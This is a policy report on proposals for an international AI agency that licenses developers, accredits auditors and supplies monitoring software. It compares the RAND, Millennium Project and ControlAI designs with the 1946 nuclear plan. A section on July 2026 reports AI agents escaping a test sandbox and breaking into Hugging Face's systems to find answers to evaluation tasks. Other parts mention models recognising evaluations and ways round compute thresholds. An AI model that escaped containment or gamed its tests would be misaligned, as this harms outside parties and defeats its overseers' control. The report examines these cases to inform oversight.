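# Proposals for a single international agency to license AI developers, accredit auditors and distribute security software

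## What the agency would do

A single international agency for AI security would license the companies that build advanced AI systems, and none could lawfully train or sell such a system without its permission. It would accredit auditors, the outside firms that examine these companies and their systems. It would also supply security software that protects an AI system or monitors what it does, and every licensed company would have to run this software. No design published so far appears to give one body all three powers in full. The closest is a design for a UN agency by the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future.

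The agency would license frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It would also accredit auditors and distribute security software. Each power is ordinary on its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators, governments approve the firms that inspect products, and software companies routinely release security fixes. Giving one agency all three powers, and authority in every country, would be new.

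### One company's path

Suppose that a company, Brackwater, wants to train a model more capable than any it has built. Both the company and the agency in this example are invented. The most detailed process to base the example on comes from *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The paper sketches a hypothetical national regime for the United States that covers only security and has government staff carry out inspections. The example here adds a licence, private auditors and the agency's own software.

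Brackwater starts by registering the model, telling the agency what type it will be, whose computers it will use and how much training compute it is expected to need. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is a rough proxy for capability, and a company can estimate it before the model exists. Mitch and colleagues offer illustrative thresholds. Below 10²³ FLOP, a company registers its models, meets baseline security controls and vouches for its own compliance. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it faces a yearly audit. Above 10²⁶, where Brackwater's model would fall, a company faces regular audits, tests of its defences by government hackers and continuous reporting.

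Brackwater next prepares a security plan. It searches its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers for weak points and writes down how it will meet the agency's requirements. Some requirements specify in detail how a control must work, while others specify only the result, such as preventing a hostile state's spies from copying or altering the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for much tighter control of AI, also calls for a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to build or use. Its licensing requirements range from a simple notification for weak systems to quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability for the strongest, and the company must give those guarantees before development starts.

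Brackwater then picks an auditor from the agency's list. The auditor's people visit the data centre, interview executives and security staff, walk through the training process and compare the plan with what they find. Companies' own reports on their security have a poor record. The US Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits of a sample in 2019 found missing login protections and badly managed software flaws. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors. The US health department found similar problems when it began checking how health care companies protect medical records, as Mitch and colleagues recount.

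The agency accepts the auditor's report and grants Brackwater a licence on condition that it installs the agency's software. The package would plausibly include access controls for the model weights, filters that catch requests for help with crimes, and monitors that track the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) and raise an alarm when one does something it shouldn't.

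After that, the agency sends repairs for any flaws it finds in its software, and Brackwater must install them by a deadline. Brackwater also keeps changing its model, and the agency has to decide which changes need a new review. A policy brief from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble an existing licence and bring no significant gain in capability. Some such shortcut seems unavoidable. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for US federal agencies, fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not cleared.

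A year later, an intruder logs in with a stolen password and copies part of a model. Brackwater has 72 hours from discovery to report the theft, the deadline in the RAND regime. Inspectors find that engineers had turned off the monitor on some machines because it slowed their work. The agency probably would not suspend the licence immediately. In the American regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators mostly reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful failures and start with a repair plan that sets deadlines. Brackwater misses the deadlines in its plan, pays a fine and finally loses permission to operate until it fixes the fault.

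Suspension suits airlines better than AI developers, because a suspended airline's planes stay on the ground. If the agency suspended Brackwater, the company's model would still be on its disks and as easy to steal as before, so the agency would have to keep sending the company security updates.

### Who checks whom

People use the words licence, certification, accreditation and audit loosely, but the differences between them affect what an agency can do. A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority can withdraw it. Certification is a statement by a qualified body that a product, firm or process meets a written standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do its work. In an audit, someone outside the team responsible for a firm or system examines it against a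 standard.

A licence is harder for an unwilling company to avoid than other approvals are. An American company cannot run a reactor without one, but a defence contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up its clearance and sell something else. A firm can likewise trade without a certificate unless a law or a customer requires one.

Licensing involves four steps. A standard-setter writes the requirements, an accreditor decides who is fit to examine companies against them, an auditor examines the companies, and the licensing authority uses the results to decide whether to grant a licence. A weakness in an early step undermines the later ones, since even an excellent auditor can do little with a vague standard. This is a current problem for AI, as Mitch and colleagues still described the industry's security standards as underdeveloped in 2025.

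Governments have divided these tasks in different ways. Under the first draft of the EU's AI Act, as *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) explains, a national authority designates private "notified bodies", which assess the makers of high-risk systems that need an outside check and approve the makers' quality management. Malta's technology regulator does more itself. According to *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it sets the standards, approves the auditors and certifies the AI systems. The auditors must be independent of the applicant and have expertise in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI. They review the code to check whether what the system does matches the company's technical description.

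| Job | Draft EU AI Act | Malta's regulator | Mitch and colleagues | Single agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the requirements | EU law | The regulator | The regulator, drawing on national technical standards | The agency |
| Approves auditors | A national authority | The regulator | No one; no private auditors | The agency |
| Examines the company | Notified bodies | Approved private auditors | The regulator's staff | Accredited private auditors |
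| Gives final approval | Notified bodies | The regulator | The regulator | The agency |

Separate bodies can do most of these jobs without much harm. Engineers' associations and industry groups can write standards, and an accreditor needs expertise more than police powers. Licensing, however, requires a body that can stop a company that refuses to comply. NERC, the American electricity industry's standards group, for example, relied for years on voluntary rules to keep the grid reliable. Some companies did not fully follow them, NERC itself asked for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise violators.

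*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes leaving regulation to national governments and having an international agency harmonise their standards on matters such as risk thresholds, safety cases and information security. Governments might eventually let the agency's auditors into their data centres.

Combining these jobs in one agency creates conflicts of interest. An agency that both approves auditors and relies on their reports has some reason to overlook a bad auditor, because it would share the blame. (Private auditors also have a conflict when the firms they examine pay them.) Supplying software makes the problem worse. If an intruder gets into Brackwater through a flaw in the agency's program, the agency would have to investigate a breach that it caused. Supplying the software is the job with the strongest case for being given to a separate body.

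### Three meanings of AI cybersecurity

How much each power would achieve depends on what people mean by AI cybersecurity. The term has at least three meanings, which a preliminary draft of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released in December 2025, separates: securing AI systems, thwarting attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. The guidance is for any organisation that uses AI, but the same division works for the companies that build it.

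Most of Brackwater's security plan aims to secure AI systems, which means protecting models from theft and tampering. The required software does this most directly, through access controls and timely repairs. Audits show whether the controls are in place.

Thwarting attacks means protecting people outside the company from its model. Even a company that guards its weights perfectly can sell a hacking assistant to any paying customer, or run an agent that breaks into other people's computers unprompted. Licensing is the agency's most useful tool against these attacks, because the agency can refuse permission to build or release a model, or grant it only if the model has misuse filters and monitors.

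Using AI for defence means using models to find and repair security flaws and detect intruders. Licensing would do little to support this and could hinder it, since any filters it requires to block attackers may also block defenders who ask the same questions. The agency could help most by distributing software, provided that this includes defensive tools as well as access controls.

Accreditation serves none of these aims directly. It gives the licensing authority a reason to believe what auditors report about the first two.

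### The incident of July 2026

One incident in the summer of 2026 involved all three meanings. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents broke out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, got into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed this. The agents were largely trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and, according to OpenAI's first notice (2026), used their own AI models to reconstruct what had happened.

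OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system as it stood in late August, after the company had studied the incident, so it may overstate how well the July monitors would have done. The incident is still a very clear case for compulsory monitoring, because having the tool did not ensure that OpenAI used it. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at or above a set level of capability use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations.

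The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A licence that covered only the sale of AI systems would not have applied to it. To cover such a case, the agency's authority and software would have to extend to unfinished models and internal tests in a company's laboratories, which is much more than most product regulators require.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models had not needed to break out. An accreditor would therefore have to check whether a testing firm can contain the systems it tests as well as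 evaluate them.

American politicians reacted within days. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example, according to the newsletter report *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

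### Why international, and why one body

The case for an international agency rests on three premises. Researchers had stated versions of all three by July 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out what international bodies might do about AI.

One premise of these proposals is that harm from AI crosses borders. People can use a model from almost anywhere, and an accident or attack can do damage anywhere, so a state's strict rules may not protect even its own citizens.

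Another reason for an international licence is that companies can move, or threaten to move, from a state that requires licences to a neighbour that does not, and the neighbour gains their business. Ho and colleagues make the point about governments, which have incentives to undercut each other's rules and already hear the argument that regulation harms their competitive position. If every important state required the licence, companies would lose this incentive to leave.

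The remaining premise is that security knowledge is scarce and worth pooling. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. Hugging Face announced the July break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until the 20th. A shared place to report such incidents might have revealed the link sooner. Companies have begun to try this without an agency. In August, an industry alliance proposed that members share reports of incidents involving AI agents, though Axios noted in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) that the scheme gives no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging information.

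Pooling expertise and software in one agency has two familiar risks. If the agency depends on a few companies for its experts, it may come to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public, a problem called regulatory capture. And if every developer runs the same security software, a failure in it could stop or endanger all of their systems, which makes the software a single point of failure.

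Suppose that all three premises hold. They support international rules and some shared expertise, and they leave open how many bodies should do the work. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, accepted much of this reasoning and still divided the work among four institutions. They listed eight functions:

- conducting or supporting safety research
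- building consensus on opportunities and risks
- developing frontier AI
- distributing access to it
- setting safety standards
- helping states to apply the standards
- monitoring compliance
- controlling inputs such as computing power

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" divides this work between two institutions. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and "possibly" monitor compliance, which includes audits, certifications and licences. A separate Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI systems and share them, including for fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure. The paper raises the concern that the systems best able to protect people would also be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. It leaves open whether another grouping of these functions would work better.

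The case for a single agency also assumes that these powers work better together than apart. That assumption has some merit, because an auditor who found a flaw at one company could trigger a repair at all of them the same week, and a company that refused the repair would risk its licence. Separate bodies would need an agreement for each of those steps.

An agency whose own software runs inside every developer's laboratories would be more intrusive than any of the forms of international monitoring that Ho and colleagues compared. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Jurisdictional certification is more intrusive, because an international body must approve a state's regulatory system, though it leaves individual firms to that state. In the most intrusive form, inspectors enter data centres. Ho and colleagues warned that the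 more intrusive the monitoring is, the harder it may be to get states to agree to it.

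## Two written designs for licensing AI

The Millennium Project's design has national governments issue licences and a UN agency certify each government's licensing system. That should make it easier for states to accept, although the agency might also put its own software inside every licensed AI. ControlAI's plan would create national regulators, with no international agency. The regulators would license developers and data centres above fixed levels of computing power and could order a model's shutdown. Both documents are sketches. The Millennium Project's is a list of recommendations from a survey, and ControlAI's is a brief of a few pages.

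### A UN agency that certifies national licences

Jerome Glenn, a futurist who heads the Millennium Project, led its study of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The design, published in the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), covers only nonmilitary systems. The study defines AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act on its own to solve new problems, at about human level or above. Anything less capable counts as narrow AI, including the chatbots of the time.

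The UN agency would certify jurisdictions, as in civil aviation, a model that one survey participant recommended. To be certified, a government would have to base its licences on independent audits, verify developers' security and staff vetting, write liability laws for AGI and have authorised outsiders make unannounced inspections. If a developer repeatedly committed serious offences, governments and the UN agency could cut off its chips and electricity.

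The developer's main test would be an initial audit before licensing, in which it would have to prove that its system is safe and follows recognised values, such as those published by UNESCO and the OECD. Auditors would also check the training material for bias. Survey participants rated several further conditions, including proof that the system shuts down automatically when it breaks its rules.

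The report does not define proof. In slides from the previous November, The Millennium Project (2023) suggested simulations that test whether the system acts on the right values. However, a model may recognise the test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, himself cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often recognised when it was in such an evaluation. One survey participant thought "safety" too vague to prove and suggested starting with a few clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and demanding formal proof that a system avoids them. Auditors would then have specific behaviours to check for, though a formal proof about a large neural network would still be very hard to produce.

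The report is also unclear about what the UN agency would certify. In most places it refers to national licensing procedures, so the agency would review each country's rules and perhaps repeat the review every few years. Elsewhere it refers to "UN certification of a national license" and requires the developer's proof before that certification. On this reading, the agency would approve every AGI in the world individually, effectively making it a licensing authority. It would need far more staff and far more access to companies than an agency that only reviewed countries' rules.

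The report requires audits to be independent and inspectors to be "authorized", but it gives no one the power to accredit auditors and does not specify who authorises inspectors. A government could meet these requirements by picking the auditors itself, including ones that depend on the national AI industry for work.

### The built-in audit software

Software inside each licensed system would keep checking it after the initial audit. The Millennium Project describes this software in three recommendations, which may refer to one program or to three. In one, the software would pause the AGI and trigger an evaluation when the AGI did something undesired that its designers had not anticipated. In another, it would connect the AGI to national regulators so that they could audit it in real time. In the third, the UN would "consider" developing governance software for every certified AGI and updating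 it continually, like anti-virus software.

Suppose that Brackwater, the invented company from the previous section, runs a licensed AGI that starts copying itself to outside servers. The software would detect this, pause the system and alert the national regulator, which would be linked to the UN agency. Evaluators would then work out what had gone wrong. The Millennium Project's 2023 slides went further by letting the audit software turn off an AGI that departed from approved values or crossed its guardrails. The 2024 report makes the power to turn a system off a separate requirement and gives it to both humans and an automatic mechanism.

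The report does not specify who would write, install or control the software. Its recommendations on pausing and real-time auditing are addressed to developers, so developers would presumably build those parts. Governments would create the procedure that connects everything. The UN is asked only to consider the anti-virus idea. The report also does not specify who would have the right to stop a system, or who would be to blame if stopping it did damage.

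These gaps matter a great deal because the software would be a single agency's most unusual power. Developers who write their own monitors can make them lenient. But if the UN agency writes the monitor and can trigger it remotely, it can shut down systems that hospitals and power companies in many countries may depend on, and one faulty update could stop them all. Governments with poor relations with the UN, or with each other, would be unlikely to install it willingly.

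One participant asked who would carry out continuous audits and which organisation was truly impartial. Another warned that an off switch could have destructive effects and that someone could trigger it by mistake or in an attack, and proposed switching off parts of an AGI instead of the whole. One participant raised a more basic doubt about whether the software could work, arguing that a program might have to decide whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle before it could decide that the AGI had broken a rule. Narrow AI, on this view, could at most calculate well-defined indicators for humans to judge. This objection is weaker than it was in 2023 because monitors like OpenAI's now exist, but they look for particular kinds of misconduct, and "not aligned with values" is a much vaguer instruction.

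### Who took part and what they preferred

The Millennium Project used a real-time Delphi, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. In an ordinary Delphi study, organisers send experts a series of questionnaires, each based on the results of the previous one. In the real-time version, participants can return at any time before the deadline to read other people's comments and change their own answers.

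Published accounts give different numbers of participants. The 2024 report lists 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, of whom 229 gave at least one answer. (It gives 113 as the number who answered nothing, but 338 minus 229 is 109.) Each governance model received between 179 and 190 ratings. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* gives 335 participants from 65 countries, which is close to the number who signed in and includes over a hundred people who answered nothing. Another Millennium Project web page gives 299 experts from 47 countries, and the publisher of Glenn's book on the study advertises 300. The 299 may be a slip for 229, but neither page has an explanation. The relevant figures for the ratings are the 229 people who answered and the smaller totals for each question.

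The 2024 report is similarly loose about an earlier phase, saying that the team submitted 22 questions to 55 leading experts. The team interviewed about 25 and, in the words of the 2023 slides, "documented another 30". The slides list YouTube and OpenAI's blog as the sources for Sam Altman's contribution. The Millennium Project's report on that phase discloses that some views came from online statements. Altman and others on the list did not endorse the design that followed, and may not have known about it.

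Participants scored each proposed rule out of ten, and the report gives the share who scored it nine or ten. Rules about human control were the most popular. Three quarters of participants gave a nine or ten to a rule that an AGI cannot disable an off switch under human control, and 70% gave one to the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. The share was 57% for requiring proof of safety before a licence is granted and 55% for audit software that pauses the system.

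Most participants wanted an off switch, but only a minority were enthusiastic about the institutions and software that might operate it. National licensing procedures got 39%, UN governance software 33% and the real-time link between every AGI and national regulators 29%. The report does not break down the lower marks, so a seven counts the same as a zero. One participant liked the UN software but gave it only a seven because it seemed unrealistic.

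People rated the effectiveness of the five governance models from very low to very high. The table gives the number who chose high or very high.

| Governance model | High or very high | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, with narrow AI systems applying the rules | 90 of 179 | 50% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some work with the UN's telecommunications and development bodies and the World Trade Organization | 85 of 184 | 46% |
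| AGI that emerges from many developers and that no one owns | 84 of 187 | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 of 180 | 42% |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 78 of 190 | 41% |

(The report gives 51% and 47% for the first two, because it adds percentages that it has already rounded.)

The UN agency got one more favourable rating than an arrangement in which nobody owns AGI, so the results don't show a clear preference for it. People rated each model separately, so some may have favoured both, but that would suggest weak preferences. The model nearest to a single agency came last. Its low score may reflect its split into two divisions, which several commenters thought unworkable because the border between narrow AI and AGI is hard to draw.

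A survey like this is good at collecting objections, and the comments are the most useful part of the report. It can also show which ideas appeal to people who follow the subject, but it is poor evidence that a design would work. The clearest sign of this is that 60% of participants gave top marks to the rule that an AGI should respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, slightly more than gave top marks to requiring proof of safety before a licence. One participant pointed out that the laws are a plot device, and that Asimov mocks them in his own stories as insufficient and contradictory.

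The Millennium Project recruited participants through its local branches and contacts, so the sample was not a cross-section of AI researchers or governments. Europe supplied 39% of participants and Africa about 3%. They included Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers on AI safety, as well as consultants, retired officials and two science fiction authors. Participants could read one another's comments before settling on a score, so the 229 responses were not fully independent. No one had experience of governing AGI, so even an ideal panel would have been guessing about effectiveness.

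### What the 2025 UN panel recommended

Glenn then chaired a panel of experts on AGI. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, had called for the panel in 2024. Its nine members included Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese AI policy expert Xue Lan. They released their report on 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

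The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI to consider four proposals. The first was a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments of dangers. The second was an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI. The third was a UN framework convention that would define levels of risk and match each with a response, from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for the riskier work. The fourth was a UN study of whether to create an AGI agency. The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a suggested model but considered AGI far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

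The report's certification proposal consists only of one sentence about the urgency of building governance structures, which also opens an earlier passage on the purpose of UN governance. This looks like an editing mistake. It appears both in the English text that the blog dw2 quotes in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) and in the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). Glenn's later slides, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, probably contain the intended text. In them, the system would identify best practices and certify AGI's security, development and use, and someone would verify that an AGI has human values, stays under control and does not deceive. The slides do not specify who would do this or how.

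The panel's report is much more cautious than the 2024 design. It drops the UN software and the requirement to prove safety before getting a licence, and it proposes only a feasibility study for the agency. Governments may find this easier to accept, but they would still have to make the hard choices later.

Even these steps depend on states that have not taken them up. The Council can only advise. In April 2025 it was still hoping for permanent observer status at the General Assembly, according to the declaration sent to the UN Secretary-General by a Slovak diplomat (Galbavy, 2025, *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*). In May 2026 Glenn's slides still listed the special session, the feasibility study and a model law for national licensing "for discussion". The same slides quote Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, as saying that the panel had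 no working group on AGI and that most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and concentration of power. Some of the resistance came from people with ties to industry, and some from ordinary academics.

Glenn's own timetable is far more urgent. Glenn (2026) argues in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* that national licensing systems and a UN agency must exist before anyone releases AGI on the internet. By one of Glenn's definitions, the deadline may have passed. The earliest stage of AGI in the May 2026 slides covers systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and some people think these already exist. The 2024 design applies to systems that can also edit their own code, which the slides place two to five years away. A company and a regulator could therefore reasonably disagree about whether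 the company needs a licence yet.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* avoids most of that argument by using numbers. It proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent national regulators, which would issue three licences.

A developer would need a training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, in line with the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The plan would have to include a procedure for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The RAND sketch that Brackwater's story drew on would require only a yearly audit for a model of this size.

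The compute licence would apply to cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do, so that nobody could secretly rent enough chips to train an unlicensed model.

A company that wants to build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically when the change adds little capability.

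The two thresholds measure different things. The training threshold is a total amount of arithmetic, and the data-centre threshold is a speed, so dividing one by the other gives a time. For a data centre exactly at its threshold:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP per second = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

That assumes every chip runs at full speed without a break. At half speed, the job would take more than six years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, twelve times the threshold. The compute licence therefore applies to data centres much too small to train a frontier model in a useful time.

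The threshold is low enough that a university could reach it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format that developers often use for training, so about a hundred of them would be enough. The brief also does not specify a number format. The same chip runs about twice as fast in a less precise format, so whether a data centre exceeds the threshold could depend on which format is used.

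A low threshold makes evasion harder but does not rule it out. A developer could spread its training over a dozen data centres, each just under 10¹⁷, and in principle finish in a little over three months. Doing this without a training licence would still be illegal, but none of the twelve operators would have to check the developer's identity, so the regulator might not find out. Moving data between sites would slow the work, perhaps a lot. A better rule would apply to the total computing power that one customer uses across all data centres.

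The regulator's powers over rule-breakers are stronger than anything in the Millennium Project's design. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or an application. A developer that broke one of four prohibitions could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted by the regulator and face criminal prosecution. The prohibitions cover:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
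- AI for which no one has made a safety case
- AI that can escape its environment or reach outside systems in ways that the regulator considers unsafe
- AI that improves or develops other AI

Deletion solves a problem from Brackwater's story, where a suspended company still had a dangerous model on its disks. The third prohibition closely matches the July 2026 incident and would have applied even though an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. But the prohibitions may be too broad to enforce as written. UNCPGA reported in 2025 that companies increasingly use their strongest models to speed up AI research, so the last prohibition would ban ordinary work at every frontier developer.

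### A dangerous model below the threshold

A compute threshold saves a regulator from examining thousands of harmless models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute the most suitable measure at present for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny. Because compute is only a proxy, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold as a first filter that triggers closer examination, and updating it as the technology changes.

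Suppose that a small company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of ControlAI's threshold, and then fine-tunes it, or trains it a little more, on data about breaking into computers. Fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of the compute used in the main training. *Beyond the Threshold* uses a model of this size to argue that fine-tuning can produce harmful abilities in a particular field while total compute stays well under the legal threshold. The company needs no training licence for either step, and no application licence, because that licence covers only changes to licensed models. A data centre at half of ControlAI's computing limit would need no compute licence and could do the main training in about 230 days at full speed.

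Only the prohibitions still apply to models below the thresholds. A model that breaks into outside systems by itself would probably violate the third prohibition. A model that only tells a criminal how to break in might violate none except the ban on AI without a safety case. Read literally, that ban would require a safety case for every AI system, however small, so the thresholds would no longer spare harmless developers much work. A narrower reading would not cover the model that advises the criminal. Under either reading, the regulator has to know that the model exists, and it was supposed to find out through the thresholds.

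The Millennium Project's design has no compute threshold, so it would not exempt a model for being small. It would exempt an excellent hacking model that can do little else, because such a model is not AGI by the study's definition. About half of the survey's participants gave the highest rating to a clear distinction between rules for AGI and rules for narrow AI. The proposed UN agency with two divisions would have had one for narrow AI, but this was the least popular option, and the report does not describe what that division would require.

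Changing the threshold would not fix all of this. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume progress comes from bigger training runs, but companies have increasingly improved their models by having them reason for longer when they answer. A developer can use a lot of computing power this way without adding to the training total. ControlAI's compute licence handles this better than its training licence, because a data centre needs the compute licence whether its chips train models or run them.

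The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes to regulate large developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating individual models. This would improve oversight of a frontier developer's smaller models and internal experiments, because the regulator could examine them all without measuring each one. It would not cover a small company with a model built for hacking. To catch such a model, a regulator needs tests of what models can do and a way to find the models it should test. ControlAI mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" beside its compute thresholds but names none, and a benchmark of general intelligence could easily miss a model with one narrow skill.

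### A model whose weights are already public

Public weights are a harder test for licensing, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without its developer's help. A developer might obtain a licence and publish a model's weights before researchers discover that the model could help people make a biological weapon.

The Millennium Project's audit software would be of little use once other people had copies of the model's weights. A separate program runs the weights, so anyone with a copy could use a program that leaves out the monitor. They could also keep the computer offline, which would stop the monitor from reporting to a regulator or receiving updates. Developers might try to train a safeguard into the weights, but users could weaken it by training the model further. A national regulator could withdraw the licence, which would stop the original developer from selling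 the model, but every other copy would still work.

The Millennium Project wanted the UN agency to be able to govern decentralised AI. Its proposed tools, such as intercepting chips or electricity, suit a few large offenders but would fail against thousands of private users. One participant remarked that if people can own computing equipment privately, "none of this can be enforced." That is about right for individuals, but governments could still act against companies that offer the model commercially.

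Under ControlAI's proposal, the regulator could delete only the copies of an AI system that it can find, and a national regulator has no authority over copies abroad. People who modify the model would need an application licence, but the regulator would not know who they were. Data centres with a compute licence could refuse customers who ran the dangerous model, but only if they could tell what customers were running, which identity checks do not reveal. And a single user can often run a large model on one server with eight chips, less than a tenth of the data-centre threshold.

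The regulator has much more leverage before publication. It could require developers to keep the weights secret as a condition of the training licence, or allow publication only after testing what the model can do once users have fine-tuned it and removed its safeguards. Neither ControlAI's brief nor the Millennium Project's list of requirements contains a rule on publishing weights. Such a rule would have to apply in every country where someone could train a comparable model, because one release anywhere makes the weights available everywhere. That is a better argument for an international licence than either document gives. It also means an agency would have little time to act, since it could not take back a mistaken approval.

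## Nuclear energy and the AI agencies modelled on it

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous nuclear activity and license the safer ones. The Soviet Union rejected it. In 1957 governments founded a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material but does not license reactors. Most proposals for an AI agency based on nuclear institutions copy the IAEA. One draft treaty is closer to the 1946 plan and would let its agency refuse permission to train an AI model.

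### The Atomic Development Authority

Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the 1946 plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of its thinking. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that endorsed their work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) starts from the conclusion that a ban on atomic weapons would fail even with inspectors to enforce it. As long as nations ran their own uranium mines and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant's owners intended.

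The consultants proposed making the activity itself illegal, whatever its purpose. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium. Only the Authority could mine them, run the plants that made bomb material and do research on explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove a motive. The consultants also doubted that a body that only did inspections could recruit good scientists or keep up with the technology.

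Nations could do the safer work under licence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes how a country that wanted a research reactor would send the design to the Authority for approval and advice, then receive a licence to build it and a lease on the fuel. The Authority's researchers would visit from time to time to help and to inspect. Licences would go to governments, so the Authority would not deal directly with private groups.

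The licence was enforceable in large part because the authority leased out the fuel. Power reactors use up their fuel, so a country that broke the terms would eventually have to ask the same authority for more. An AI agency that required developers to use its own security software would have similar leverage, because it would both license and supply them.

But the consultants planned to lease "denatured" plutonium and uranium, in the mistaken belief that nobody could use them in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that such denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed it was at the time. The consultants had therefore drawn part of the line between safe and dangerous activities in the wrong place. They expected the line to move, however, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it.

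Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had picked as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), kept the Authority and its licences and added punishments. Running a dangerous project without a licence would be an international crime, on the same list as illegally possessing a bomb. No country could use its UN Security Council veto to protect a violator.

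### Inspection, the veto and who disarms first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then settle how to check compliance. The United States, the only country with the bomb, refused to give it up until the controls were working.

Gromyko's order of steps exposed the Americans, who would disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Baruch's exposed the Soviet Union, because it began with a survey of Soviet uranium and thorium that would give away secrets before the Americans had given up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its unknown scientific progress and its unknown uranium supplies, and the Americans wanted to see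 both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Zaidi and Dafoe see a general obstacle to arms control here, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one country may reveal enough to endanger the country being inspected.

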